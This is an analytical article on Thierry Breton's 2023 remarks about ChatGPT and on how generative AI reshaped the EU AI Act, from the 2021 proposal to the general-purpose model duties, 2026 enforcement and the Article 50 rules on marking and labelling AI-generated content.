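# Thierry Breton's response to ChatGPT and generative AI in early 2023

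## What Breton said about ChatGPT in February 2023, and the law he was defending

On 3 February 2023 the news agency Reuters published written comments on ChatGPT by Thierry Breton, then the European Commissioner for the Internal Market. ChatGPT is a chatbot from the American company OpenAI that writes articles, essays, jokes and poems in response to a prompt. OpenAI had released it to the public for free in late November 2022. Breton told Reuters that ChatGPT showed why Europe needed "a solid regulatory framework" for artificial intelligence (AI). He meant the AI Act, a draft EU regulation that the European Commission had proposed in 2021 and that EU lawmakers were still negotiating.

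Foo and Mukherjee (2023) first reported Breton's comments in a short dispatch, *Exclusive-EU's Breton warns of ChatGPT risks, AI rules seek to tackle concerns*, which quoted one passage from him. Their longer version of the same day, *Exclusive-ChatGPT in spotlight as EU's Breton bats for tougher AI rules*, added a second passage, several paraphrased remarks and some reactions from industry. Both articles described his comments as the first on the chatbot by a senior EU official. ChatGPT was two months old, and a study by the bank UBS had rated it the fastest-growing consumer application in history. Some experts feared that people would use such systems for plagiarism, fraud and misinformation. Some American public schools and the French university Sciences Po had already banned ChatGPT.

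### Breton's office and the draft law

Breton, a former French finance minister, oversaw industrial and digital policy at the Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission drafts EU laws but cannot adopt them. Under the ordinary legislative procedure, it sends its proposal to the European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, where ministers from the member states sit. The two have an equal say, as the European Parliament noted in *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), its summary of the proposal. Each prepares its own amendments, and their negotiators then meet in trilogues, with the Commission present, to agree on one text that both institutions must approve. Once adopted, a regulation applies directly in every member state. In February 2023, Breton could argue for the draft and his officials could take part in the talks, but he had no vote on the outcome.

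Foo and Mukherjee wrote that Breton had proposed the rules "last year", which would mean 2022, and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ repeated the error in its copy of the story. Breton and Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president for digital affairs, presented the proposal on 21 April 2021, as Agence Europe reported in *European Commission proposes new rules on artificial intelligence*. The Commission had therefore written its draft nineteen months or more before ChatGPT's release, when no product like it had a mass public, but Breton argued that the draft suited ChatGPT anyway. His case had hardly changed since the Commission's 2021 press release, *Europe fit for the Digital Age*, in which he paired AI's "immense potential" with "a number of risks".

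The European Commission's draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), based its heavier duties on what people would use an AI system for, and those duties did not apply to most software. The Commission described four levels of risk.

| Level of risk | Examples from 2021 | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring by public authorities; harmful subliminal manipulation; live biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions | Ban |
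| High | Software that sorts CVs, credit scoring, exam scoring, AI in robot-assisted surgery | Duties on data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy, and a conformity assessment before sale |
| Limited | Chatbots, deep fakes | Duty to inform people |
| Minimal | Spam filters, AI in video games | No new duties; voluntary codes of conduct |

The levels can overlap, as Orssich (2021), a Commission official, noted in slides from that June. For example, a chatbot that screens job applicants would have to meet the duties for high-risk systems and also tell applicants that it is a machine.

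Whether a system counts as high-risk depends mostly on its "intended purpose", which the Commission defined as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is whoever develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. This definition works well for CV-sorting software, because the company selling it has to say what it is for, but badly for ChatGPT, which OpenAI offered for no particular purpose. Read on its own, the 2021 text would probably have required OpenAI to do little more than tell users they were talking to a machine.

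Foo and Mukherjee did report that the "EU draft rules" treated ChatGPT as a general-purpose AI system, meaning one with many possible uses, including high-risk ones such as choosing job candidates. That category entered the text during the negotiations. The *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022) from appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, pointed out that neither the Commission's 2021 draft nor its impact assessment had considered it.

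### The remarks one by one

In the first two of his four quoted sentences, Breton wrote that AI offers "great opportunities for businesses and citizens, but can also pose risks", and concluded that "we need a solid regulatory framework to ensure trustworthy AI". The European Commission had used nearly the same phrase almost two years earlier, when it promised "a solid European regulatory framework for trustworthy AI" in the memorandum attached to its 2021 proposal. There, the Commission defended the framework as a way to protect people, give companies a level playing field and strengthen European industry. Breton was asking the co-legislators to finish a bill they already had, with ChatGPT as a new reason to hurry.

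He added that trustworthy AI should be "based on high-quality data". The 2021 draft required providers of high-risk systems to use training data that was "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete" and to examine it for possible biases. This duty did not cover chatbots without a high-risk purpose. If he meant his remark literally, Breton was asking for more than his own institution had proposed. He may equally have been describing the Act's general aim, and it is unclear from the printed comments which he meant. Extending the duty to these chatbots would have been difficult because developers train models like the one behind ChatGPT on enormous quantities of text, and it is hard to see how anyone could certify that much text as free of errors.

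The second pair of sentences is about transparency. Breton said people should know that they are "dealing with a chatbot and not with a human being", a duty already in the 2021 proposal. His next point, that transparency was "also important with regard to the risk of bias and false information", is much vaguer. A user who knows that a machine wrote an answer still does not know whether it is true. Breton did not say in the printed remarks who should disclose what. He could have meant a warning on the screen, or an account from OpenAI of how it had trained and tested its model. The Commission had proposed something like the latter for high-risk systems, whose instructions for use would have to state their accuracy and limitations, but nothing comparable for chatbots.

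The reporters paraphrased the rest of Breton's remarks. The most concrete is that he "wants OpenAI to cooperate closely with downstream developers of high-risk AI systems" so that those developers can comply with the Act. For example, a small software firm might build a tool for ranking job applicants on top of OpenAI's model and sell it under its own name. Under the 2021 definitions, that firm is the provider of a high-risk system, so it has to document how the system works and show that the training data was sound. But OpenAI trained the model and holds most of that information, so the firm cannot comply unless OpenAI shares it. The paraphrase doesn't make clear whether Breton wanted a legal duty to share or only voluntary cooperation. Either way, the main burden stays with the downstream firm, so the demand on OpenAI is fairly modest. Foo and Mukherjee also reported that the Commission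 was working with Parliament and Council to clarify the rules for general-purpose systems, so Breton evidently did not think the text was finished on this point.

The evidence is weakest on copyright, and no version of the Reuters story quotes Breton on it. In the long Reuters version, the statement that Breton expected the coming talks with lawmakers to cover "these aspects" comes right after a sentence about allegations that generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video on request) infringes copyright. Hurst (2023) kept that order in *ChatGPT in the spotlight as the EU steps up calls for tougher regulation* for Euronews. In VOA's *EU Takes Aim at AI*, a re-edited copy of the Reuters story, the statement instead follows the remarks on chatbots and false information, and copyright comes up several paragraphs later. Reuters' own order is the better guide, and on that reading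 Breton did promise to raise copyright. That would have been new, because the 2021 proposal set no copyright rules for training data.

These concerns are all about harms that people could already point to in early 2023, and the remedies are all duties on companies that sell a product. Breton did not mention humans losing control of AI systems, or human extinction. Reuters printed only a few sentences from him, so the omission is weak evidence of what he thought, but it fits the draft he was defending. The Commission had modelled the high-risk rules on EU product-safety law, such as the rules for machinery and toys, and had defined high risk as a danger to health, safety or fundamental rights from a particular use.

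### The doubts in the same story

Companies told Reuters that they feared the "high risk" label, which would bring stricter compliance requirements and higher costs. Reuters also cited an appliedAI survey in which 51% of respondents expected the AI Act to slow their AI development.

The survey is evidence of worry among startups, but not of their reaction to ChatGPT, because appliedAI collected the answers between mid-October and mid-November 2022, before OpenAI released the chatbot. It published the results on 12 December. With help from national AI associations, appliedAI surveyed 113 startups and other AI developers in Austria, France, Germany, Poland, Sweden and the Netherlands. Estimates of the number of AI startups in Europe at the time ran as high as 1,600. appliedAI cautioned that it did not know how well its respondents understood the Act, and about a third of them had not looked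 into it before the survey.

The 51% is also less exact than it looks, because it comes from a multiple-choice question that appliedAI marked "N=142", which is more than the number of companies in the sample. The 142 are probably answers rather than firms. If so, about 72 firms expected a slowdown, or about 64% of the sample. Around 16% expected the Act to help their business. About 12% were considering leaving the EU or giving up AI, though the executive summary puts that figure at 16%. The companies had an interest in lighter rules and were predicting the effects of a text that was still changing.

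More relevant to Breton's case, between 33% and 50% of the startups surveyed thought their main product would count as high-risk, whereas the Commission's impact assessment had assumed 5% to 15%. The startups may well have overestimated, since they were classifying themselves under an unfamiliar law. But if the true share were close to theirs, the Act would be much less selective than the Commission had said. And 45% considered their system general-purpose, so rules written with OpenAI in mind could also apply to small European firms.

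Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, which backed OpenAI financially, also argued for restraint. He had written that week, in Microsoft's *Meeting the AI moment* (2023), that regulation should "center on the highest risk applications". This did not rule out regulating others, and in the same passage Smith wrote that technologies like AI "require new rules of the road" and that some organizations would not behave responsibly of their own accord. The post did not mention the AI Act and came out before Breton's comments, on which Microsoft declined to comment. Smith's position was close to the Commission's 2021 design, which also kept its heavy duties for the riskiest uses. It also suited Microsoft and OpenAI, since rules on applications fall first on whoever builds the application, and only indirectly on the maker of the underlying model.

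The sharpest criticism came from an unnamed partner at an American law firm, who said that generative AI "has been newly included in the definition" and that regulators "are struggling to keep up with this pace". This is a poor example because the Commission's definition of an AI system had covered software that generates "content" since April 2021. The explicit words "generative AI systems" were added later, but appliedAI was already using them in its questionnaire in October 2022, before ChatGPT's public release.

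The lawyer was right on the larger point. The Act's definition covered ChatGPT, but its main duties depended on a system's intended purpose, and ChatGPT had none. A month later, Volpicelli (2023) reported in the Politico article *ChatGPT broke the EU plan to regulate AI* that the chatbot was sending EU rule-makers "back to the drawing board".

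## How generative AI changed the draft AI Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal was poorly suited to general-purpose AI systems, which can serve uses their makers did not plan. The European Parliament's researchers noted that the proposal "focuses on the specific utilisation of AI systems", but OpenAI had named no particular use for ChatGPT.

In the earlier example, a small firm builds a CV-screening tool on OpenAI's model and so becomes the provider of a high-risk system. If the tool ranks women's CVs lower than men's, the cause may lie in the model, which the firm cannot fully inspect. OpenAI's position under the draft Act changed a great deal between 2021 and 2023, but the firm's hardly changed.

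| Text | What the CV firm owes | What OpenAI owes as maker of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | All the duties for high-risk systems | No binding duty to help the firm |
| Council position, December 2022 | The same | Information for the firm and, after further Commission rules, adapted high-risk duties; neither if it excludes all high-risk uses in good faith |
| Parliament position, June 2023 | The same, if the tool poses a "significant risk" | Testing, risk reduction, data governance and registration of the model, whatever its use |
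| Final Act, agreed December 2023 | All the duties for high-risk systems | Documentation, information for the firm, a copyright policy and a summary of training content; more for the most capable models |

### The Council's work before ChatGPT

The member states take six-month turns chairing the Council, and the country in the chair drafts the compromise texts. Slovenia was the first to deal with general-purpose AI, and chose to exempt it. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), dated 29 November, stated that such systems "shall not be considered as having an intended purpose", so selling one would trigger no duties under the Act. Anyone who built one into a regulated product, like the CV firm, would become the provider and take on all the duties. Slovenia added that makers of general-purpose systems should cooperate with such firms "as appropriate", but only in a recital,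 which explains an EU law's articles and creates no duties of its own.

France took over the chair in January 2022. Its draft of 13 May, the Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), deleted the exemption and added three articles on general-purpose systems that "may be used as high risk AI systems". For these systems, the draft replaced "intended purpose" in the high-risk rules with possible use. Since people can use OpenAI's model to screen CVs, OpenAI would have had to meet the requirements on risk management, training data, documentation and accuracy, and check its own compliance. France left out the requirements on logging and human oversight, which are easier to apply to a finished product. It also exempted small and medium-sized companies.

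The Czech presidency then softened the French version. Under the Council of the EU's *General approach* (2022), makers of general-purpose systems would have had to meet the high-risk requirements only after the Commission had adapted those requirements in an implementing act, a set of detailed rules that the member states' representatives help to control. The Commission would have had up to 18 months after the Act entered into force to write these rules.

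The duty to help downstream firms could take effect before those rules did. Under this duty, makers of general-purpose systems "shall cooperate with and provide the necessary information to" companies that build high-risk products on them. Breton's remark in February 2023 that OpenAI should cooperate closely with downstream developers is very close to this wording, so he was probably describing a legal duty that ministers had already endorsed rather than asking for voluntary help.

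However, a provider could escape all these duties, including the duty to share information, by excluding every high-risk use in its instructions. If OpenAI had done this, the CV firm would have been breaking OpenAI's terms and could not have demanded help. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it did not count if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI might have struggled to meet that condition because millions of people were using ChatGPT for many different purposes.

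ChatGPT had no influence on this text. The member states' ambassadors approved it unanimously on 18 November 2022, before OpenAI released the chatbot on 30 November, and ministers adopted it on 6 December, according to *Council of EU* (2022), a Council press release of that day. The Council's definition of a general-purpose system was still broad enough to cover ChatGPT, since it listed "question answering" among such a system's functions. It also listed image recognition and translation, which may help explain why 45% of the startups in appliedAI's survey thought their own systems were general-purpose.

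Before the ministers met, the business lobby BusinessEurope objected that regulating general-purpose AI broadly "defies the logic of the risk-based approach" and warned that Europe could lose access to such systems in high-risk areas. The point about logic is fair, since it is odd to regulate a developer that has not chosen a use if the danger comes from the use. But exempting the developer leaves a firm that uses the model to screen CVs responsible for the quality of something it did not make.

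### Parliament turns to the models

Natali Helberger of the University of Amsterdam and Nicholas Diakopoulos of Northwestern University agreed that general-purpose AI did not fit the risk-based approach, but concluded that the approach was too limited. In *ChatGPT and the AI Act*, an AlgoSoc essay from early 2023, they argued that generative AI differs from the systems the Act was written for because it has no fixed context of use and because so many people can use it.

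Their main argument is that the high-risk duties might apply to general-purpose AI too late. The customer decides what such a system is for, so the duties might apply only once a customer had put it to a high-risk use. By then, they wrote, any bias or unlawfully used data in the model has already passed into every product built on it. The Council's exception made this worse by leaving providers with incentives "potentially close to zero" to think about safety from the start. But classing all generative AI as high-risk because someone might use it that way could lead to over-regulation.

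Helberger and Diakopoulos therefore proposed a separate "general-risk category" with its own duties. They also wanted the makers of very large models to check regularly for risks to society, as the largest online platforms must under the EU's Digital Services Act, and regulators to examine contracts between providers and customers, since OpenAI was already deciding in its own terms of use which uses carried greater risk. They gave little weight to the good-faith condition, which would have limited the Council's exception. Their argument about timing still holds, at least for the CV firm, which cannot retrain the model if it finds a bias.

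Parliament's first idea was less ambitious. According to reports mentioned by Helberger and Diakopoulos, it wanted the high-risk list to include AI-generated text that readers could mistake for human writing. They doubted that authenticity was the main problem, and such an entry would have covered much harmless writing. By mid-April, The Japan Times reported, members were racing to update their rules on generative AI, which had not featured prominently in their plans as recently as February.

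The result was a set of duties for "foundation models", Parliament's name for large models on which others build applications. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* quotes the definition: a model "trained on broad data at scale", designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The Council's draft regulated systems that someone might put to a high-risk use, whereas Parliament's regulated the model itself. GPT-4, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that OpenAI built on its models.

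Two parliamentary committees adopted the text on 11 May by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council*. The full Parliament adopted it on 14 June. SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023) gives the vote as 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions.

The law firm Gibson Dunn summarised the duties in *European Parliament Adopts Its Negotiating Position on the EU AI Act* (2023). Before release, the maker of a foundation model would have to test it, govern its training data, secure it against attack and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and rights. The maker would also have to register the model in an EU database. Makers of generative models would have to tell users that content was AI-generated, design safeguards against illegal output and publish a summary of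 the copyrighted material used in training. Fines for breaching the foundation-model rules could reach €10 million or 2% of annual worldwide revenue, whichever was higher.

These duties would have applied to OpenAI even if nobody had used its model to screen a CV. Another law firm, Fieldfisher, called the May version "extremely far-reaching and complex" in *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*. It thought that if the rules had already been in force, models such as GPT-3 and Google's PaLM 2 would probably have had to leave the market at once. Few providers could have complied immediately, so this is a better argument for a transition period than against the duties themselves.

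Breton's own remedy was narrower. In February, Reuters had reported only that the Commission was working with Parliament and Council to clarify the rules for general-purpose systems. Breton went further on 13 June, the day before the vote, when he told members, in French, that the negotiators had to make sure the Act gave "concrete answers" to the challenges of general-purpose AI, naming ChatGPT and OpenAI's image generator DALL·E. The European Parliament's *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023), the official record, shows that he then proposed transparency, chiefly a digital marking on AI-generated content.

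In the same speech, Breton welcomed Parliament's additions on high-risk classification, governance and innovation, but did not mention the duties to test foundation models and reduce their risks. He said that the Commission's proposal already covered bias and disinformation. This is hard to reconcile with the 2021 text, which required training data to be checked for bias only in high-risk systems. Marking pictures and text as machine-made lets people know their origin, but does not help a job applicant whom a biased model has ranked too low.

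### The dispute of November 2023

By autumn the negotiators had to combine the two approaches. The Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), a note from the Spanish presidency dated 28 November, described them as aimed at different parts of the supply chain but motivated by the same concerns. The week before, France, Germany and Italy had rejected any binding rules for foundation models.

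The three governments wanted the makers of these models to regulate themselves and the law to apply to high-risk applications. *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023), published in Fortune, explained that the Act would then have covered ChatGPT but not GPT-4. Largely as in the 2021 draft, the CV firm would have had binding duties, while OpenAI would have been held only to its own promises.

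Meyer attributed the change of course mainly to national industry. Germany's government was promoting the AI company Aleph Alpha. In France, Cédric O, a former digital minister close to President Macron, led lobbying for the startup Mistral. These motives are plausible but do not show whether the proposal was good. One advantage was that it kept the Act's original focus on uses. Axel Voss, a German member of Parliament, answered that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information for others, "which is exactly what we ask for in the AI Act".

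The Commission offered a compromise that replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and kept the heavier duties for the most powerful ones. Under the version Spain sent to member states on 28 November, a model would count as having high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10^26 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU would count as having a significant impact on the market. Meyer called the compromise "weak sauce" compared with Parliament's position and thought the talks would quite likely run into 2024.

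The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December, after a final round of 37 hours. In *Statement by Commissioner Breton*, Breton (2023) celebrated a "binding but balanced framework" for large models and described his approach as "regulate as little as possible, as much as needed". He listed "let developers self-regulate" among the objections that lawmakers had overcome. This puts him against the governments of Germany, Italy and his own country, France, on the main point, since they had just asked for self-regulation. However, he did not mention their request and blamed the pressure on companies "backed by non-EU countries". He published the statement after the deal, so it is better evidence of what he was willing to defend than of what he argued for during the dispute. Still, the compromise came from the Commission and fits his description, because its duties were binding but much lighter than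 Parliament had wanted.

The final Act requires every maker of a general-purpose model to document it, give downstream developers the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Makers of free and open-source models need only the copyright policy and the summary, unless the model poses a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of serious harm across society. Makers of models with systemic risk, open or closed, must also evaluate them, run adversarial tests that try to make them misbehave, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

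The draft of 28 November would have required all makers of general-purpose models to evaluate them, but the final Act requires this only for models with systemic risk. Most models therefore face rules close to the transparency that Breton had stressed, while Parliament's tougher demands remain mainly for the largest. The CV firm gets a legal right to what it most needed from OpenAI, information about the model's capabilities and limits, but no guarantee that the model is suitable for ranking people.

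### Had ChatGPT overtaken the law?

Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two rapporteurs for the Act, told colleagues on 13 June 2023 that generative AI had taken him "by surprise and by storm". His co-rapporteur, Brando Benifei, said that the text had previously left out systems like ChatGPT. Both statements support the common account that ChatGPT took lawmakers by surprise. The Japan Times found only one mention of the word "chatbot" in the Commission's 108-page proposal.

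Uuk (2026) disputes this account in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*. Risto Uuk heads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. He writes that the institute and others warned the Commission in August 2021 that its draft did not address general-purpose AI, and that ChatGPT made this already known gap "politically impossible to ignore". Uuk helped shape the rules he defends, so he has an interest in this version of events.

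The Council's documents support him on the main point. Slovenia had added "generative AI systems" to the definition of AI a year before ChatGPT came out, and France had drafted duties for general-purpose systems six months before. Benifei's remark is therefore roughly true of the Commission's proposal, apart from the duty to disclose a chatbot, but not of the Council's position. Uuk is too generous in describing the Slovenian draft as an early hint that general-purpose AI might need its own treatment, because the draft proposed to exempt general-purpose AI.

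He also makes the French proposal sound closer to the final Act than it was. The duties in that proposal still depended on whether someone might put a system to a high-risk use, and a provider could avoid them by ruling such uses out. Parliament removed that condition in spring 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous. Parliament might have done so anyway, but there is little sign of it before then, and Tudorache's own words suggest otherwise. So lawmakers knew of the problem before ChatGPT but decided to regulate the models themselves only after it.

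Breton gave members a third version in the June debate, saying Europe had shown "anticipation" because it had been working on AI rules since 2021. That is true of the Act as a whole but not of what the Commission proposed on general-purpose AI. Breton partly conceded this a minute later when he called the subject an important task for the negotiations. By December his account was closer to Uuk's. He wrote that large models and consumer applications had gained prominence during the talks and that "our democratic bodies adjusted the legal proposal to these changes".

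### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties for makers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now request information from a provider, evaluate a model, demand that the provider reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, compared with the 2% Parliament had proposed for foundation models. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025, including those behind ChatGPT when Breton was commissioner.

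The AI Office, a department of the Commission, alone enforces these rules. Uuk put the office's staff at more than 125 in July 2026. A panel of 60 independent experts can alert it to systemic risks. Providers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Nearly a thousand stakeholders took part in drafting it. The more than twenty signatories include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. Meta refused to sign, and Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both must still obey the Act, but they have to show by other means that they comply with the rules covered by the parts they didn't sign.

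The Commission supervises models, but national authorities generally oversee the AI systems built on them. The CV firm would therefore normally answer to a national authority, while OpenAI answers to the Commission's AI Office for the model. The division is less clear if OpenAI sells its own CV-screening tool. In April 2026, the Council of the EU (2026) was still negotiating how to divide responsibility when one company makes both the model and the system.

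## Labelling AI-generated content: what Breton asked for and what became law

In the 2023 debates, "labelling" could mean chatbot disclosure (telling people they are talking to a machine), a label (a visible notice on a picture or text), or a marking (a sign in the file or content that software can read). A watermark is a marking hidden in the content itself, for example in tiny changes to an image's pixels.

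Breton asked at various times for three kinds of disclosure, which help different people. A bank's customers need to know when they are talking to a chatbot. People who see a fake photograph online need a visible label, and social networks need markings that their software can detect to add such labels automatically.

| | Commission proposal, April 2021 | Breton in 2023 | Final Act, Article 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
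| Chatbot disclosure | Duty on the provider | Supported it in February | Duty on the provider |
| Visible label | Duty on professional users, for deepfakes | Suggested it in May for AI-made images, as a voluntary step | Duty on professional users, for deepfakes and some texts |
| Machine-readable marking | None | Asked for it in June, for images, videos and texts | Duty on the provider, for audio, images, video and text |

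### From chatbots to "marquage numérique"

In February, Breton said that people should know when they are dealing with a chatbot. The Commission's draft already included this duty. Vallet (2023), of the French data-protection authority CNIL, quoted the wording in a slide: "natural persons are informed that they are interacting with an AI system". The duty covers only the conversation itself, so if a user copies ChatGPT's answer into an email, it doesn't require anyone to tell the recipient where the text came from.

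Breton turned to labelling AI-generated content in May, while promoting voluntary rules for the years before the Act applied. An AFP report of 24 May in Business Recorder quoted him as saying that "many things could be implemented without going through the law" and gave labels on AI-generated images as one of his examples. AFP paraphrased the example, so his exact words are unknown, but a label "saying" that AI produced an image sounds like one for people to read.

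He did not repeat the idea on 1 June, when a member of the French National Assembly asked him about ChatGPT. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu* (2023), he listed bots and deepfakes as limited-risk AI, said the draft Act answered all of the member's questions, and added that the European Parliament could still propose amendments on generative AI.

Twelve days later, in Strasbourg, he made his broadest request. According to the European Parliament's French record, he told members that transparency meant identifying what generative AI creates ("images, vidéos, textes") by adding a digital marking to it ("en y ajoutant un marquage numérique"). He called this central to the trust of users and consumers. He made no exceptions, and he did not say who should add the marking or whether people as well as software should be able to read it.

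In English this became a call for watermarks. Szucs (2023), in *EU lawmakers to vote on world's first law regulating artificial intelligence*, a report for the Turkish agency Anadolu that a blog reposted, quoted Breton as saying "We need to label anything that is AI-generated by tagging them with watermarks". Lisinska and Castro (2024), in *The AI Act's AI Watermarking Requirement Is a Misstep*, used a more faithful translation, which also ends in "digital watermarking". The usual French terms for a watermark are "filigrane" and "tatouage numérique", and Breton used neither. His word, "marquage", is wider and can also mean metadata, which is information stored in the same file as a picture without changing the picture, so the French record doesn't show him choosing a technique. The English versions may come from the live interpretation in the chamber.

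Szucs also quoted him as saying that the EU was "gradually phasing in a new world order". In the French record, he spoke of the possibility of gradually establishing a world standard ("d'établir progressivement une norme mondiale"). Talk of a world standard is ordinary for an EU commissioner, and Vestager had made much the same point just before him when she mentioned the "Brussels effect", the tendency of companies to follow EU rules outside the EU as well.

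### What the draft already required

Breton told members that Parliament, Council and Commission agreed on the need for transparency, which he explained as marking content. They did agree, but on the older and narrower duties in Article 52 of the 2021 proposal, which had one rule on chatbots and another on deepfakes. *Generative AI Transparency* (2024), a brief from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, quotes the deepfake rule, which covered images, audio and video that resemble "existing persons, objects, places or other entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic. Anyone who used AI professionally to make such content had to disclose that it was artificial, with exceptions for crime-fighting, free expression and the arts.

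Benifei said in the same debate that Article 52 already provided for watermarking "di fatto" (in effect), though he wanted the trilogue to specify it more clearly. He overstated what Article 52 required, at least in the Commission's draft. The rule did not cover text, and someone who published a deepfake could have complied by adding a caption. OpenAI would not have had to mark anything that ChatGPT or DALL·E produced.

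In the December 2023 deal, the negotiators added a duty to mark AI-generated content. Breton had publicly asked for one six months earlier, but so had Benifei, who spoke before him that day, so it is hard to say how much Breton influenced its inclusion.

### Jourová's request to the platforms

People often confuse Breton's speech with a request that Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the Commission, had made eight days earlier. On 5 June, Jourová asked the 44 signatories of the EU's voluntary code of practice on disinformation, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok, to deal with AI-generated content. AFP's *EU wants to 'clearly label' AI-generated online content* describes the request as a new "track" in the code. She asked companies that had built generative AI into their services, such as Microsoft with Bing, to stop people from using it to produce disinformation. She asked companies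 whose services might spread such material to recognise and label it, so that users could see "that this is the robot speaking".

Jourová wanted the companies that distribute content to add visible labels immediately. Breton was talking about a sign added to the content under a law he expected to apply only in 2026. The confusion may arise partly because Breton also spoke to reporters on 5 June. Chan (2023), in *Europe calls for tech companies to fight disinformation by labeling AI-generated content*, mentions him near the end, but only for his plans to visit Twitter, OpenAI and other companies in California.

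Birchard (2023), in *AI content* for the German broadcaster DW, pointed out that the platforms had no obligation to comply and faced no sanctions if they refused. Twitter had left the code in May. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank, told Birchard that there was no guarantee platforms could detect AI content in real time, and expected results "far from 100%". Jourová said that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had reassured her on this point, though she quoted his answer only as "Yes, but we are developing".

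Renda's objection is a good argument for marking. A platform that has to guess whether AI made a picture will make many mistakes, but if the image generator has marked the picture, the platform only has to read the marking. So Jourová's request would have been easier to meet once Breton's was law. In the meantime, on 26 September, Jourová commended the large platforms for "starting to put in place safeguards" that tell users about synthetic content, and urged them to do more before elections, according to Akin Gump's *Signatories to the Code of Practice on Disinformation Fight Online Disinformation* (2023).

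### Article 50 of the final Act

Article 50(2) of the final Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a form that software can read, so that others can detect that AI made or altered it. Breton had not mentioned audio in June. The duty also covers specialised systems, such as a tool that only clones voices, although Lisinska and Castro describe it as a duty on general-purpose ones.

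The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". Providers may also take costs and the state of the art into account. The duty does not apply to systems that only assist with standard editing, such as spelling checkers, or that do not substantially change the user's input.

Deployers, the organisations and professionals who use an AI system in their work, are responsible for visible labels. They must disclose deepfakes, though in a film or an obvious satire they can do so in a way that does not spoil the work. They must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. This exception does not apply to deepfakes, but someone who makes a deepfake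 for purely private, non-professional reasons is not a deployer and has no duty to label it.

The editorial exception makes sense for a newspaper, which is responsible for its articles however it produces them. But it depends on how seriously the newspaper reviews them, which readers cannot check. *Labelling deepfakes under EU law*, a journal article on Article 50, argues that labelling all artificial content, and indicating when no human has adequately edited it, would avoid many problems. That proposal is closer in scope to Breton's June wording than to the law.

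### A news article under both versions

Suppose a local newspaper uses a chatbot to write a report about a flood and an image generator to make a photorealistic picture of the town's main street under water. An editor reads the report, corrects two figures and publishes it under the newspaper's name.

Under Breton's wording of 13 June, both the report and the photograph would carry a digital marking, even though an editor had checked the text. The newspaper would not have to tell its readers anything, unless he meant a visible marking.

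Under Article 50, the companies behind the chatbot and the image generator must mark their output. The newspaper must label the photograph, because it shows a real place and looks authentic. It doesn't have to label the report, because an editor reviewed it and the newspaper takes responsibility for it. If the newspaper had published the report without review, it would have to label that too. If it had used an AI-made cartoon of a flood, the provider would have to mark the cartoon, but the newspaper wouldn't have to label it, since nobody would take it for a photograph.

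A reader of this article sees a notice under the picture and may well conclude that a person wrote the text. Software could correct that impression, but only if the marking in the text is still readable after editing and copying between programs.

### The 2026 code of practice and the first watermarks

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers whose systems were already on the market appear to have had until 2 December to start marking AI-generated content, although the Commission did not mention this transition when it presented its guidance in June. Companies that breach Article 50 risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms.

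The guidance is a voluntary code of practice, separate from the one for general-purpose models. The European Commission announced it on 10 June 2026 in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, less than eight weeks before the duties took effect. Six independent experts drafted the code with input from more than 180 stakeholders. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) covers first how providers should mark content and make it detectable, and then how deployers should label deepfakes and text. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply, once the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have approved it as adequate. The Commission also promised guidelines on the scope of the duties and on matters that the code leaves out.

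One of the code's stated aims is "to promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence" (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, European Audiovisual Observatory). In 2023, Breton had similarly defended marking AI-generated content as a way to make people trust the technology.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the chatbot Claude, has started to mark text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported on 12 August that models launched in the EU after 2 August would embed patterns in their text, which Anthropic called "imperceptible". Media files would carry digital signatures in their metadata. Anthropic is applying both "wherever Claude is offered, worldwide", so an EU rule is affecting users elsewhere, much as Breton had hoped. Other governments were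 also pursuing watermarks. The European Parliament's *Generative AI and watermarking*, a briefing written after the deal of December 2023, notes that China had already taken steps to ban AI-generated images without watermarks and that the G7 had asked companies to develop them.

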